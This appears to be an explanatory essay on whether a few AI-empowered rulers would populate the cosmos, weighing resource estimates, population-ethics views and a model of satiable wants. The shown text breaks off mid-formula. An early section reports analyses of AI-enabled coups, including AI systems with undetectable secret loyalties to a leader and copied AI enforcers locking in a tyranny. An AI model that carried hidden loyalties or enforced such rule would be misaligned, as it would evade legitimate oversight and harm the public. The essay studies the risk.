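# Whether a few human rulers would fill the future with many flourishing minds or keep it small

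## The question, and what a few rulers could do with cosmic resources

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Current estimates put billions of galaxies within reach, and philosophers who study humanity's long-run future have tried to work out how many lives those galaxies could support. The number they would actually support depends on what the people in control of them want.

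Suppose one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control of the world and then of space. They could create vast numbers of happy humans or digital minds (minds that run on computers). They could also use a small fraction of their resources on their own lives, courts and projects and leave the rest idle. Which is more likely, given the motives that evolution and culture have left in people? On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, nearly all the value of such a future depends on the answer, and so does any comparison with a future in which AI systems rule and pursue their own goals.

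### Rule by a few

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could desert, resign or refuse to pay. In this hypothetical scenario, machines do the fighting, administration and production, so the rulers don't need anyone else's consent or labour.

*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes one way a few people could come to rule the world. It starts with an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If the explosion is fast and keeps going, the company or government that builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) must decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious candidate is its own board. Superintelligent labour might soon make up 99% or more of the economy. Whoever controls that labour may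 then rule the world, and outsiders would regain power only if the company or government chose to hand it over.

Forethought also draws on an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how AI could help someone stage a coup. They worry about AI systems loyal to a leader rather than an institution, about secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and about a small group with sole access to the best tools for strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons design. Even a democratic country could turn autocratic once its economy and army no longer need people. Space could concentrate power further, because the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth, and a country or company that got to it first could outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

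Power would be more widely spread if the intelligence explosion were slower, or if several projects advanced at a similar pace. But the steps that would put a few rulers in control are plausible enough to make their wishes worth asking about.

Rulers' wishes matter far more if they last. Lock-in occurs when early decisions or rulers fix the course of the future for a very long time. Past tyrannies have rarely come close to it, because tyrants die and their guards change sides. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest very tentatively that advanced AI could weaken both checks. It could let despots live extremely long lives and make them harder to overthrow, which would reduce their need to accommodate the elite or the public. An AI system committed to enforcing a constitution, or a tyranny, could make exact copies of itself that would not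 waver as a human guard might.

### How much lies within reach

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Some galaxies are already so far away that nothing from Earth could ever arrive. For a signal that leaves today at the speed of light, c, the limiting distance is

R = ∫ (c / a(t)) dt, from today over all future time,

where a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to its scale now. Because a(t) will grow roughly exponentially, the integral comes to a finite distance. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years, going by where galaxies are at present. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion.

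Ord estimates that there are about 20 billion galaxies inside that sphere, which matches the number in online discussions of who might one day own them. He calculated 17.5 billion from a published estimate of galaxy density, then rounded it to reflect the uncertainty. Galaxies vary enormously in size, so stars are perhaps a better measure, and Ord estimates that there are between 10²¹ and 10²³ of them. *A Map of the Universe*, a 2003 cosmology paper, gives a figure of about 2 × 10²¹ stars in the path of our radio signals, which is within Ord's range.

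These figures are upper limits. The volume within reach shrinks with the cube of the speed, so a civilisation whose ships averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that probes coasting between galaxies could reach about 116 million bright galaxies if launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. Even the last figure is about a fifth of Ord's, partly because it leaves out faint galaxies and partly because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands. Much of the matter may also be useless, because 98% of it is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies. All of this assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it does not, the limits could be very different.

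The journey itself would use almost none of a ruler's resources. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a self-copying machine of 30 grams that builds whatever it needs from local rock when it arrives. Launching enough of these to settle every reachable galaxy would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. With a payload of 500 tons, their upper bound, the slowest option would take some 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Nobody has built anything of the kind, and Armstrong and Sandberg claim only that the designs are compatible with known physics. Still, they note that a civilisation could spend nearly all its energy on its own amusement and have enough left for the launches many times over, which bears directly on the case of a ruler who keeps only a small court.

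The rulers also wouldn't need to hurry. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach. That is one part in five billion of the total, so waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02%. Rulers would waste the galaxies only if they stayed indifferent to them for billions of years, or made a rule against settling them that lasted as long.

But most of this wealth could never reach Earth. A ship from Earth could arrive at a galaxy more than half the limiting distance away, but nothing it sent back would ever reach us. That leaves roughly 2 billion galaxies, about a tenth of the total, for projects that must send results back to Earth. A ruler who stays on Earth has a reason to settle the others only if they care about what happens in places they will never hear from. Such a ruler would also have to fix the settlers' aims before they left. Ord warns that over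 billions of years a civilisation's values could drift until its original aims failed. Exactly copied enforcers of the kind Bostrom and Shulman describe might prevent that, if anyone can make them.

### How many lives the resources could support

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the local gathering of galaxies, and assumed it contains 10¹³ stars. If an average star supported 10¹⁰ biological humans, 10²³ people could live there at once. For digital minds, he assumed that a civilisation might get 10⁴² operations a second of computing power from one star, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. Dividing the two gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ human lives across the supercluster for every century of use.

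Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, extended the calculation to everything that probes could reach, for as long as it would stay usable. For biological lives, he supposed that one star in ten has a planet that people could inhabit, perhaps after some engineering, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. If each life lasts a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives per planet, or an average of 10¹⁵ per star. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Bostrom's estimate used 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars and came to around 10³⁵ biological lives, which is the total for the higher star count. Using rotating habitats in open space instead of planets would add many more orders of magnitude.

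The digital estimate relies on Dyson spheres, swarms of solar collectors that would capture most of a star's light and power computers working close to the physical limit of efficiency. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, puts the result at 10⁸⁵ operations or more, enough for at least 10⁵⁸ human lives run as emulations, which are working copies of human brains in software. That allows 10²⁷ operations per life, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second for a hundred years, close to the 2003 figure.

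Bostrom assumes that no alien civilisation has already claimed these resources, and the numbers would be lower if many had. Other assumptions err on the low side. His star count is at least ten times smaller than Ord's, and he leaves out the extra computation that a civilisation might gain by waiting for the universe to cool. None of these corrections would change the comparison with a small population much. A court of a million people, renewed every century for a billion years, comes to 10¹³ lives. The biological estimate is larger by 22 orders of magnitude and the digital one by 45.

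A commenter on a LessWrong repost of the passage objects that it measures value in relatively small, short-lived, human-like creatures, when digital beings might live almost forever, copy themselves, or form swarms in which the individual hardly matters. Bostrom and Shulman themselves think some digital minds could have much stronger interests than any human. So 10⁵⁸ is best read as an indication of scale, not a prediction of how many minds will exist.

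### Whether digital minds can fare well or badly

Twenty-three of those orders of magnitude separate the digital estimate from the biological one, and that gap depends on the disputed claim that consciousness does not need a biological brain. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a system is conscious if it carries out the right sort of computation, whether in silicon or in nerve cells. It would follow that a sufficiently exact emulation of a human brain is conscious, and some AI systems with a quite different design might be conscious too. Bostrom and Shulman cite the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block for views that they reject. Searle argued that a computer could run the right program and still understand nothing.

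Whether digital minds can have welfare remains an open question. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge "considerable disagreement" over what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status, meaning a claim to consideration for its own sake. On many views, nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing. If digital minds feel nothing, then on those views a galaxy of computers running the lives of cheerful courtiers would contain no welfare, and the number of lives at stake would be closer to the biological figure. That number would still be enormous, so the rulers' motives would still matter. Most of the debate about those motives assumes that digital minds can have welfare.

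### Four questions and four futures

Rulers who expanded into space would not necessarily fill it with happy people. That would depend on whether they used the resources at all, whether they used them for minds or for something else, how many minds there were, and whether those minds flourished. Minds flourish, in the sense used here, when their lives are good for them and clearly better than no life at all.

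The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A ruler might claim every galaxy to keep it from rivals, then leave them all unused. Another might build constantly but want only temples or enormous portraits. A third might want company, but only as much as one person can enjoy. A ruler who did want trillions of minds might want them as worshippers. So we can't infer much about how many minds people would make from evidence that they are acquisitive, or about how those minds would live from evidence that people like to have subjects.

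Four futures cover most of the range:

| Future | Use of resources | Number of minds | How the minds fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small court with idle galaxies | Almost none | Few | Probably well, at least for the rulers |
| Monuments without inhabitants | Heavy | Few | The same |
| Many contented lives | Heavy | Vast | Well |
| Many servile or wretched lives | Heavy | Vast | Anywhere from doubtfully to worse than not existing |

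The term "small-court future" covers both idle galaxies and empty monuments, since they contain about the same amount of welfare. The last row needs more care, because servile lives are not necessarily wretched. A digital servant designed to love its work might be perfectly content, though people will disagree about whether such a life is good. But a universe full of minds in lasting misery would be worse than an empty one.

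Rulers could also mix these futures. On Bostrom's figure, a group that left 99% of its resources idle and used 1% for contented digital lives would still create about 10⁵⁶ of them.

### What "evolved values" means

Which future the rulers would choose depends on their evolved values, meaning the motives that natural selection and culture have given people. These include hunger, lust, love of one's own children, pleasure in company, desire for rank, pity, and religious or political ideals learned from others. Few people, if any, aim to spread their genes. Natural selection favoured desires that tended to produce many descendants in the conditions our ancestors lived in, but people who use contraception still have those desires and avoid having children. To argue from evolution that the rulers would fill the universe with people, one has to show that these desires would still lead to that outcome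 in someone who could have almost anything.

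## Why the number of happy lives matters so much on the total view, and less on others

How much the rulers' wishes matter depends on what makes one outcome better than another. Philosophers disagree about that most when the outcomes contain different numbers of people, and population ethics is the study of such cases. Its best-known theory is the total view. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, write the value of an outcome on this view as

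V = N × Q,

where N is the number of individuals who ever live and Q is their average lifetime welfare. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both come to 1,000, so they are equally good. The scale has a zero point, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Lives above zero add value and lives below it subtract value.

The total view only ranks outcomes. Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that someone could accept that extra happy people make the world better and still deny that anyone has an obligation to have children. So a ruler who left the galaxies empty might do nothing wrong and still bring about a far worse outcome than if they had filled them with happy people.

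The argument that a small-court future loses almost everything runs as follows:

Premise 1: Cosmic resources could support a vast number of lives that are good for those who live them.

Premise 2: Each such life makes the outcome better in itself.

Premise 3: An extra life adds as much value to a large population as to a small one.

Premise 4: The courtiers would not be well enough off to make up for the missing lives.

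Conclusion: A small-court future contains almost none of the value that its rulers could have produced.

Bostrom's estimates support premise 1, although the largest of them assume that digital minds can have welfare. Premise 4 is mostly arithmetic. Most of the philosophical dispute is about premises 2 and 3.

### A court with one star, or one galaxy

If each of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies has 100 billion stars, there are 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars. A court that made full use of one star would use about 5 parts in 10²² of them, and a court that made full use of a galaxy would use about 5 parts in 10¹¹. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse get the same fraction for a galaxy in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) on improving the long-term future. They calculate that an ideal society spread over the Milky Way alone would achieve one 20-billionth of the value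 of the best feasible future, if value rises in proportion to resources.

If population also rises in proportion to resources, each member of the one-star court would need 2 × 10²¹ times the welfare of a person in the settled universe for the two outcomes to be equally good. For the one-galaxy court, the factor is 20 billion. A ruler with a household on one planet would use much less than a star's resources, so the factor would be even larger.

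Could extra wealth make anyone that happy? Greaves, in *Optimum population size*, sets out a simple model that helps here. Let c be the amount that each person consumes and w(c) the welfare they get from it. More consumption is always better for a person, but each extra unit helps less than the one before, and below some level c₀ life is worth not living. With fixed resources R there is room for R/c people, so total welfare is (R/c) × w(c). It is greatest where

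w(c) = c × w′(c),

where w′(c) is the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption. Beyond that point, giving resources to new people adds more welfare than giving them to people who already have plenty.

Suppose that welfare is the logarithm of consumption, w(c) = ln(c/c₀). A fixed supply of resources then produces the most total welfare when each person consumes about 2.7 times c₀ and has a welfare of 1. Now suppose that a population small enough to live well on one star somehow consumed the output of every star. Each member would have 2 × 10²¹ times as much to consume, but a welfare of only about 50. To match the total welfare of a settled universe, each would need a welfare of 2 × 10²¹. If they left the other stars unused, each would have a welfare of only about 1.

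A logarithmic curve fitted to human life may understate how much welfare redesigned minds could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and they suggest that other kinds of mind could have far better experiences than any human has had. But a ruler who could make courtiers that happy could presumably make other people that happy too, so the ratio of a large population's total welfare to the court's would stay the same. The exception would be a mind that kept turning extra resources into extra welfare without limit. A few such minds could match the welfare of a vast population, but only by using the galaxies' resources, so this would not be a small-court future.

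On the total view, rulers who kept a whole galaxy for themselves would do almost no harm, provided that someone filled the others with good lives. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose that people preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and use the rest of the accessible cosmos for whatever has the most moral value. They argue that even setting aside the whole Milky Way would leave almost everything for that second purpose.

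### Settling space with biological humans only

On the total view, a ruler could settle every galaxy and still lose nearly all the possible value by allowing only biological humans to live there. Bostrom estimates that there could be 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. If a digital life is as good as a biological one, the ruler would achieve only one part in 10²³ of the possible value. Divided among 10²⁰ stars, the digital lives come to 10³⁸ per star, a thousand times as many as all the planets together would support.

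The size of this loss is very uncertain. Using Bostrom's 2003 figures, the ratio is 10¹⁵ instead, and rotating habitats would narrow the gap further. If digital minds can't have welfare, there is no loss.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more generally that if value is proportional to resources, some uses of resources will probably produce far more value per unit than nearly all others. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with free and happy people might then still fall far short of the best feasible future. They illustrate how easily value is lost with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. Population size would be one such factor, so a future with too few people would have low value overall even if everything else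 went well.

### How the rival views rank a small court

The table compares a small court of happy people with a universe full of happy people. It excludes any harm the rulers did on their way to power.

| View | What makes an outcome better | Rank of the small court |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More welfare in sum | Far lower |
| Average | Higher average welfare | Level if the courtiers are equally happy, higher if they are happier |
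| Variable-value | Higher average welfare and, up to a limit, more people | Slightly lower if they are equally happy, higher if they are somewhat happier |
| Critical-level | More welfare in sum, counted from a threshold above zero | Far lower if most lives in the full universe exceed the threshold, far higher if most fall short |
| Person-affecting | Benefits to people who exist in any case | About level, or higher if the full universe contains misery |
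| Bounded, with a low ceiling | More welfare, until value nears the ceiling | Nearly level for a large court, lower for a tiny one |
| Suffering-focused | Less misery | Higher, unless the full universe contains no more misery |

The average view is the most favorable to a despot who wants to keep the population small. Greaves finds that, in her model with fixed resources, the best population on this view is one person, who gets everything. Chappell and colleagues note that very few moral philosophers hold the view, partly because of what they call the sadistic conclusion. Adding many people with good but below-average lives can lower the average more than adding a few people whose lives are worse than no life at all. In that case, the view implies that it would be better to add the few miserable people.

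Numbers can matter again on the average view if there are enough other beings whom the rulers can't affect, such as past people or aliens beyond their reach. Suppose there are M of them, with average welfare b. Adding n new people at level Q raises the average by

n(Q − b) / (M + n).

When M is much larger than n, this is close to n(Q − b)/M, which grows in proportion to n. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that a wide range of theories behave like this and, with a large enough background population, come to agree with some theory that adds up separate contributions. For 10⁵⁸ new lives, the background population would have to be larger still. That is possible because the universe may extend far beyond what we can observe from Earth, and may be infinite.

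Variable-value views were a compromise between the total and average views. Greaves gives the formula V = Q × g(N), where V is the value of the outcome, Q is average well-being, and g rises with the number of lives N but levels off at a limit. Suppose g(N) = N/(N + 10¹¹), which reaches half its limit at 100 billion lives. A court of a million people that lasted a billion years would contain about 10¹³ lives and already reach 99% of the limit. Filling the universe at the same average well-being would add only about 1% more value. If the court's average well-being were just over 1% higher than that of the full universe, the court would rank higher.

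A critical-level view calculates value as V = N × (Q − α), where α is the threshold. If the people in the galaxies live well above α, the case against the small court is as strong as on the total view. If they live below it, adding them makes things worse, and the loss grows with their number. Suppose α is 10 and a ruler creates 10⁵⁸ contented digital servants at level 9. The outcome is far worse than an empty universe, although every servant is glad to be alive. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on such a view. Such a future is a real possibility if people run digital minds for one task and then switch them off.

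Some philosophers replace the threshold with a range. Adding a life within that range makes the outcome neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either. This avoids the sadistic conclusion. But *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* raises the objection that, on such views, lives with nothing good or bad in them could cancel out goodness and badness elsewhere.

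On suffering-focused views, the best thing about a future with a small court may be that it leaves most galaxies unsettled. Knutsson (2024) holds that no amount of happiness can make up for misery, that there is no such thing as positive welfare, and that the best possible population is zero. He recommends a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes by the amount of misery in them and uses other considerations only to break ties. On Knutsson's view, a court would be worse than an empty universe if anyone in it suffered, but still better than trillions of settled planets where some people were bound to suffer. Chappell and colleagues object to a similar implication. They describe a world where nearly everyone has an excellent life and a few have a disease that makes life not worth living, and they think most people would prefer it to a world with nobody in it. Knutsson rejects such appeals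 to what most people find plausible.

Others might want to leave the galaxies alone for their own sake. Baum and Owe discuss the argument that natural processes have moral value even where nothing is alive. They doubt that this value is large enough to count against settlement everywhere. They argue that because it would clearly be bad to turn Earth into another dead planet, it should be good to turn dead planets into Earths.

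### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies that for any population of people with superb lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Many people regard it as a sufficient reason to reject the total view.

The Repugnant Conclusion is a weaker defence of a small court than one might expect, because people in the settled galaxies needn't have lives barely worth living. In the model with fixed resources, the best population has a specific standard of living, generally not close to zero. Greaves adds that consumption at this point is unlikely to be more than a few times the level at which life stops being worth living, and some people will find even that too low. But someone could reject the Repugnant Conclusion, adopt a critical-level view and still think that the court loses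 nearly all the possible value, as long as the people it fails to create would have lived well. Someone who ranks the court close to a universe of excellent lives has to hold that even excellent lives add little value in large numbers.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, goes further and argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. He compares three worlds:

| World | Population and welfare | Total welfare |
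|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | 100 million people at 3 | 300 million |

A+ resembles a court with a large, barely contented underclass. Everyone in A would be better off in A+, and the extra people would have lives worth living, so A+ seems better than A. Z has as many people as A+, higher total and average welfare, and no inequality, so Z seems better than A+. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. The same argument works for any Z with higher total welfare than A, however low each person's welfare is.

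Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of these steps. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny that "better than" always carries over from one comparison to the next. Huemer replies that someone whose preferences run in a circle would pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B and more again to get back to A, and could go on paying forever. Denying that A+ is better than A means calling a change bad even though it benefits everyone in A and gives the new people lives they are glad to have. Denying the remaining step means holding that equality makes things worse, which very few people believe.

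Huemer also tries to explain why Z looks so bad. We may imagine living in each world and pick the one we'd prefer for ourselves, which ignores how many other people get to live. We also struggle with large numbers and with adding up small ones. In his example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. And when we try to imagine a life barely worth living, we may easily picture one slightly worse than nothing.

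These are good reasons to give less weight to a gut reaction against Z. They don't show that the reaction is wrong, and the steps of Huemer's argument also rest on intuitions, though about simpler comparisons. Knutsson would reject the numbers, since he denies that anyone has positive welfare. But for those who think lives can be good, each way of blocking the argument has serious drawbacks.

### Neutrality about making happy people

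The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected premise 2. "We are in favour of making people happy," he wrote, "but neutral about making happy people." If he is right, leaving the galaxies empty deprives nobody, because the people who might have lived there never exist. The rulers' treatment of the billions of people already alive when they took power would matter instead.

In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer (2016) asks us to imagine a button that would create billions of happy people on several lush planets without burdening or harming anyone. He believes it would be wrong not to press it. His main argument is a comparison with suffering. It would surely be bad to create someone whose life was nothing but pain, even though that person would not otherwise have existed. If pain can make it bad to add a life, it is hard to see why happiness can't make it good. Pummer concludes that we have about as much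 reason to create trillions of happy lives across the galaxy as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

Defenders of neutrality usually accept an asymmetry on which creating miserable people is bad, but creating happy people is neither good nor bad. Chappell and colleagues raise a problem for the simplest version. Suppose rulers can fill the galaxies either with people who have wonderful lives or with people whose lives are much worse but still worth living. If neither population adds any value, each outcome is exactly as good as an empty universe, so the two outcomes are equally good, which is very hard to believe.

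A more careful version avoids the problem by holding that the wonderful lives are better than the mediocre ones, but that neither population is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as nobody at all. This implies that a universe full of wonderful lives would be no better than a lifeless one. Chappell and colleagues think this is enough to reject the view. People who share Narveson's intuition may accept this implication, since they never thought that the absence of people was a loss.

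Huemer suspects that this intuition reflects a bias towards people who already exist. He describes a couple with two children who are considering a third. The child would have a good life, but the parents would be slightly worse off, and a friend tells them it would be better not to have the child. They have a daughter anyway. Twenty years later, the friend says in front of her that it would have been better if she had never been born. The friend's first remark sounds reasonable and the second outrageous, although both express the same judgment about the same facts. Rudeness explains some of our reaction to the second, but perhaps not all of it.

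Many people may hold a weaker view, on which creating a happy person is good but much less important than helping someone who already exists. Even this view does little to justify keeping the population small. If a new life had only a millionth of the weight of an existing one, 10⁵⁸ new lives would still count for as much as 10⁵² existing ones. Leaving the galaxies empty would be unimportant only if new lives had no weight, or if the weight of each shrank as their number grew.

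### Whether value has a ceiling

Premise 3 fails if value is bounded, meaning that no outcome, however large, can have more than some fixed amount of value. In "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this idea in detail. They measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1, so a future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between those two.

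They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in our solar system at any time, all free and wonderfully happy. Suppose we could choose between having this for certain and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is far better, because the near-best future would use something like 10²² stars. Many people find this conclusion absurd, and a ceiling on value would avoid it.

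The effect of a ceiling depends on what it applies to, which might be the value of the whole universe, including any aliens in it. Leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is so large that our civilisation could change its total value only very slightly. Over such a small change, a curve that levels off is almost a straight line. Twice as many happy lives would then add almost exactly twice as much value, and the case against the small court would stand.

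The ceiling might instead apply to the difference our civilisation makes. If it is low enough, common-sense utopia, a society of a hundred billion people, could already be close to it, and filling the galaxies would add little. Suppose value is g/(1 + g), where g is the amount of flourishing measured in common-sense utopias. One utopia gets halfway to the ceiling, while a court of a million people, equally happy and lasting as long, gets only about a hundred-thousandth of the way. So if the ceiling is low, it is much easier to excuse rulers who settle for one prosperous solar system than rulers who keep only a small court.

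A low ceiling also leaves open how to count bad things. One method adds up the good and the bad separately, applies a ceiling to the good and a floor to the bad, and combines the results. On the formula above, 10²² stars of flourishing have a value of almost 1, but one star of misery subtracts 0.5. The outcome is then no better than common-sense utopia on its own, and with two stars of misery it is worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill think any floor is implausible, because a terrible future could always get worse. Without a floor, even less misery would be enough to spoil a full universe, so views of this kind could favour a small but painless society.

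The other method is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. A few stars of misery would then hardly matter. But if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by the happiness of other galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia would raise that future from no better than extinction to most of the way to the ceiling, which seems wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that any ceiling on the difference we make can favour an option even when another gives equal or better odds of reaching every level of value for the universe as a whole. They conclude that a mostly great future is easy to achieve on only a narrow range of views, and that these views aren't very plausible. Someone who finds the gamble with extinction absurd might reasonably prefer to accept the problems of a ceiling.

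### Acting under uncertainty between views

Each of these views faces a serious objection, so it would be odd to be certain of any of them. Simply following the likeliest view is risky for someone who divides their confidence among many. They might give their favourite only 10%, and would then sometimes choose an option they are 90% sure is worse. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord examine an alternative that treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. It involves multiplying the value of an outcome on each view by the probability that the view is correct, then adding up the results.

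They show that as populations grow, this method increasingly favours whatever is best on the total view, even for someone who thinks that view unlikely. Suppose a ruler can choose between a court of 10¹³ people at welfare level 10 and a population of 10⁵⁸ people at level 5. The court is better by 5 units on the average view, while the larger population is better by about 5 × 10⁵⁸ units on the total view. If a unit is worth the same on both views, the method favours the larger population for anyone who gives the total view a probability of more than about 1 in 10⁵⁸.

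But a unit of value on one view needn't be worth the same as a unit on another. Greaves and Ord compare four people at level 50 with sixteen at level 25, for someone who gives the total and average views equal probability. The larger group is 200 units better in total and 25 units worse on average, so its expected advantage is 87.5. If we multiply every value on the average view by a million, which leaves that view's rankings unchanged, the smaller group is better by over 12 million. Without some way to compare units across views, we can't use this method to rank the two groups.

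One solution is to scale the total and average views so that they give equal value to a change that is good on both, such as raising everyone's welfare by one unit in a fixed population. For 100 billion people, this adds 100 billion units to the total and 1 to the average, so one unit on the average view would equal 10¹¹ on the total view. That factor is far too small to offset 10⁵⁸ lives.

Another solution is to treat the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views. Common-sense utopia, a modest but happy future, has a value of 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. The average is about 0.53, which would make it more than half as good as the best feasible future. They reject this solution because the weight of the unbounded view would depend on how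 large the reachable universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that it is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this solution would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight in choices between outcomes of a fixed size to less than a billionth of what it had been.

The method used to compare moral views can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with a bold one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the gap in value between extinction and the best future counts equally on every view, the bold option is worse than extinction. If one instead matches the views pair by pair on the cases where they agree, the bold option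 is much better than the cautious one.

Greaves and Ord find it plausible that a view could prevail in this way in real decisions, not only in theory. They also have some sympathy for readers who would therefore reject the method, since an improbable view should perhaps not decide everything just because its numbers are large. Their result doesn't cover theories on which some outcomes can't be ranked against each other, including many versions of Narveson's intuition. The view that prevails may also be a critical-level view rather than the total view, in which case it would favour a full universe only if most people there lived above the threshold.

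Large numbers also matter on views that give special weight to misery. If one in a trillion of 10⁵⁸ people had a wretched life, there would be 10⁴⁶ such lives. Someone who gave even a small probability to the view that no amount of happiness can make up for those lives would have a very strong reason to prefer the small court.

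## Whether rulers with vast resources would run out of uses for themselves

A ruler could fill the galaxies with happy people without accepting any theory of population ethics, because they might have no better use for the galaxies. One person can use only so much, and a ruler who already has all the comfort they want may as well use the rest to benefit other people. This is the main argument for optimism about rule by a few, because it would hold even if the rulers were only slightly kind.

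Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets out, and then questions, an argument that very rich people would give away most of their extra wealth. Most people want things for themselves and also care somewhat about others. Extra resources soon stop being useful for most of what they want for themselves. Their concern for others levels off more slowly, since there is usually someone else to help. People with little money therefore spend it mainly on themselves, but once they are rich enough they should start giving away most of each extra dollar. After an intelligence explosion, the people who make society's decisions could be millions or billions of times richer than people are now. They might then use nearly everything they own to do good, even if they only weakly wish to.

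### The argument in numbers

Suppose a ruler has resources R, spends c on themselves and gives away the rest. Let their satisfaction be

U = ln(c) + k(R − c),

where k is the satisfaction they get from giving away one more unit. The logarithm represents satiable wants, because going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much satisfaction as going from 1 million to 2 million. The other term is linear, so twice the gift is worth exactly twice as much to the ruler, however much they have already given.

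One more unit of spending on themselves adds 1/c, while one more unit of giving adds k. The ruler therefore stops spending on themselves at

c = 1/k.

Anyone with less than 1/k gives nothing. Anyone with more keeps 1/k and gives away everything else, so the share they give is

1 − 1/(kR),

which gets closer and closer to 1 as R grows.

Suppose someone with $100,000 a year is on the verge of giving, so 1/k is $100,000. If they became a million times richer, they would have $100 billion a year. They would still spend $100,000 of it, or a millionth, on themselves and give away the rest.

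A far more selfish ruler might give nothing away until they had the entire output of a star. If they owned just one galaxy of 100 billion stars, they would still give away all but a hundred-billionth of it.

The exact shape of the curve for the ruler's own wants hardly matters, as long as an extra unit eventually adds less than k. Many people think comfort levels off even faster than a logarithm. Going from $10,000 a year to $20,000 seems to help a person much more than going from $1 billion to $2 billion, although both add the same amount on a logarithmic curve.

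But the argument does need some lasting concern for others. Without it, k is zero, and a ruler would give nothing away even if their own wants ran out. Logarithmic wants never run out. On a scale that starts at $1 a day, spending $1,000 a day scores about 7 and spending 10³⁰ dollars a day scores about 69, and doubling either budget adds 0.69. A completely selfish ruler with such wants would keep spending on themselves until no galaxies were left. A selfish ruler whose wants stopped at some point would leave the remaining galaxies idle.

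### How much people say they want

There is some evidence about how much people want for themselves. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. People chose among lottery prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Depending on the country, between 8% and 39% chose the $100 billion prize.

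Economists often assume that wants are unlimited. *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article from CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity, complains that evidence against this assumption is hard to publish. According to the article, journal editors and reviewers called insatiable wants a founding principle but never identified any evidence for it. The article is hardly neutral, since it comes from researchers whose own work met this resistance. Still, Bain and Bongiorno's results make it hard to claim that everyone always wants more.

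These results are less encouraging for the optimistic argument than they first appear. Most people turned down the $100 billion, though anyone with even a weak linear concern for others should have taken it and given most of it away. They may have thought only about their own lives, as the question invited them to, and no real money was at stake. But a ruler who reasoned the same way would leave the galaxies unused.

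The people with unlimited wants tended to value power, success and independence more. Anyone who took control of the world would probably resemble them more than they resembled the majority. That doesn't mean such a ruler would have linear wants, because a person with logarithmic wants would also choose the largest prize, as would someone who planned to give it to charity.

### When the share given stays the same

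The optimistic result disappears if the ruler's concern for others levels off as quickly as their own wants do. Let

U = ln(c) + w ln(R − c),

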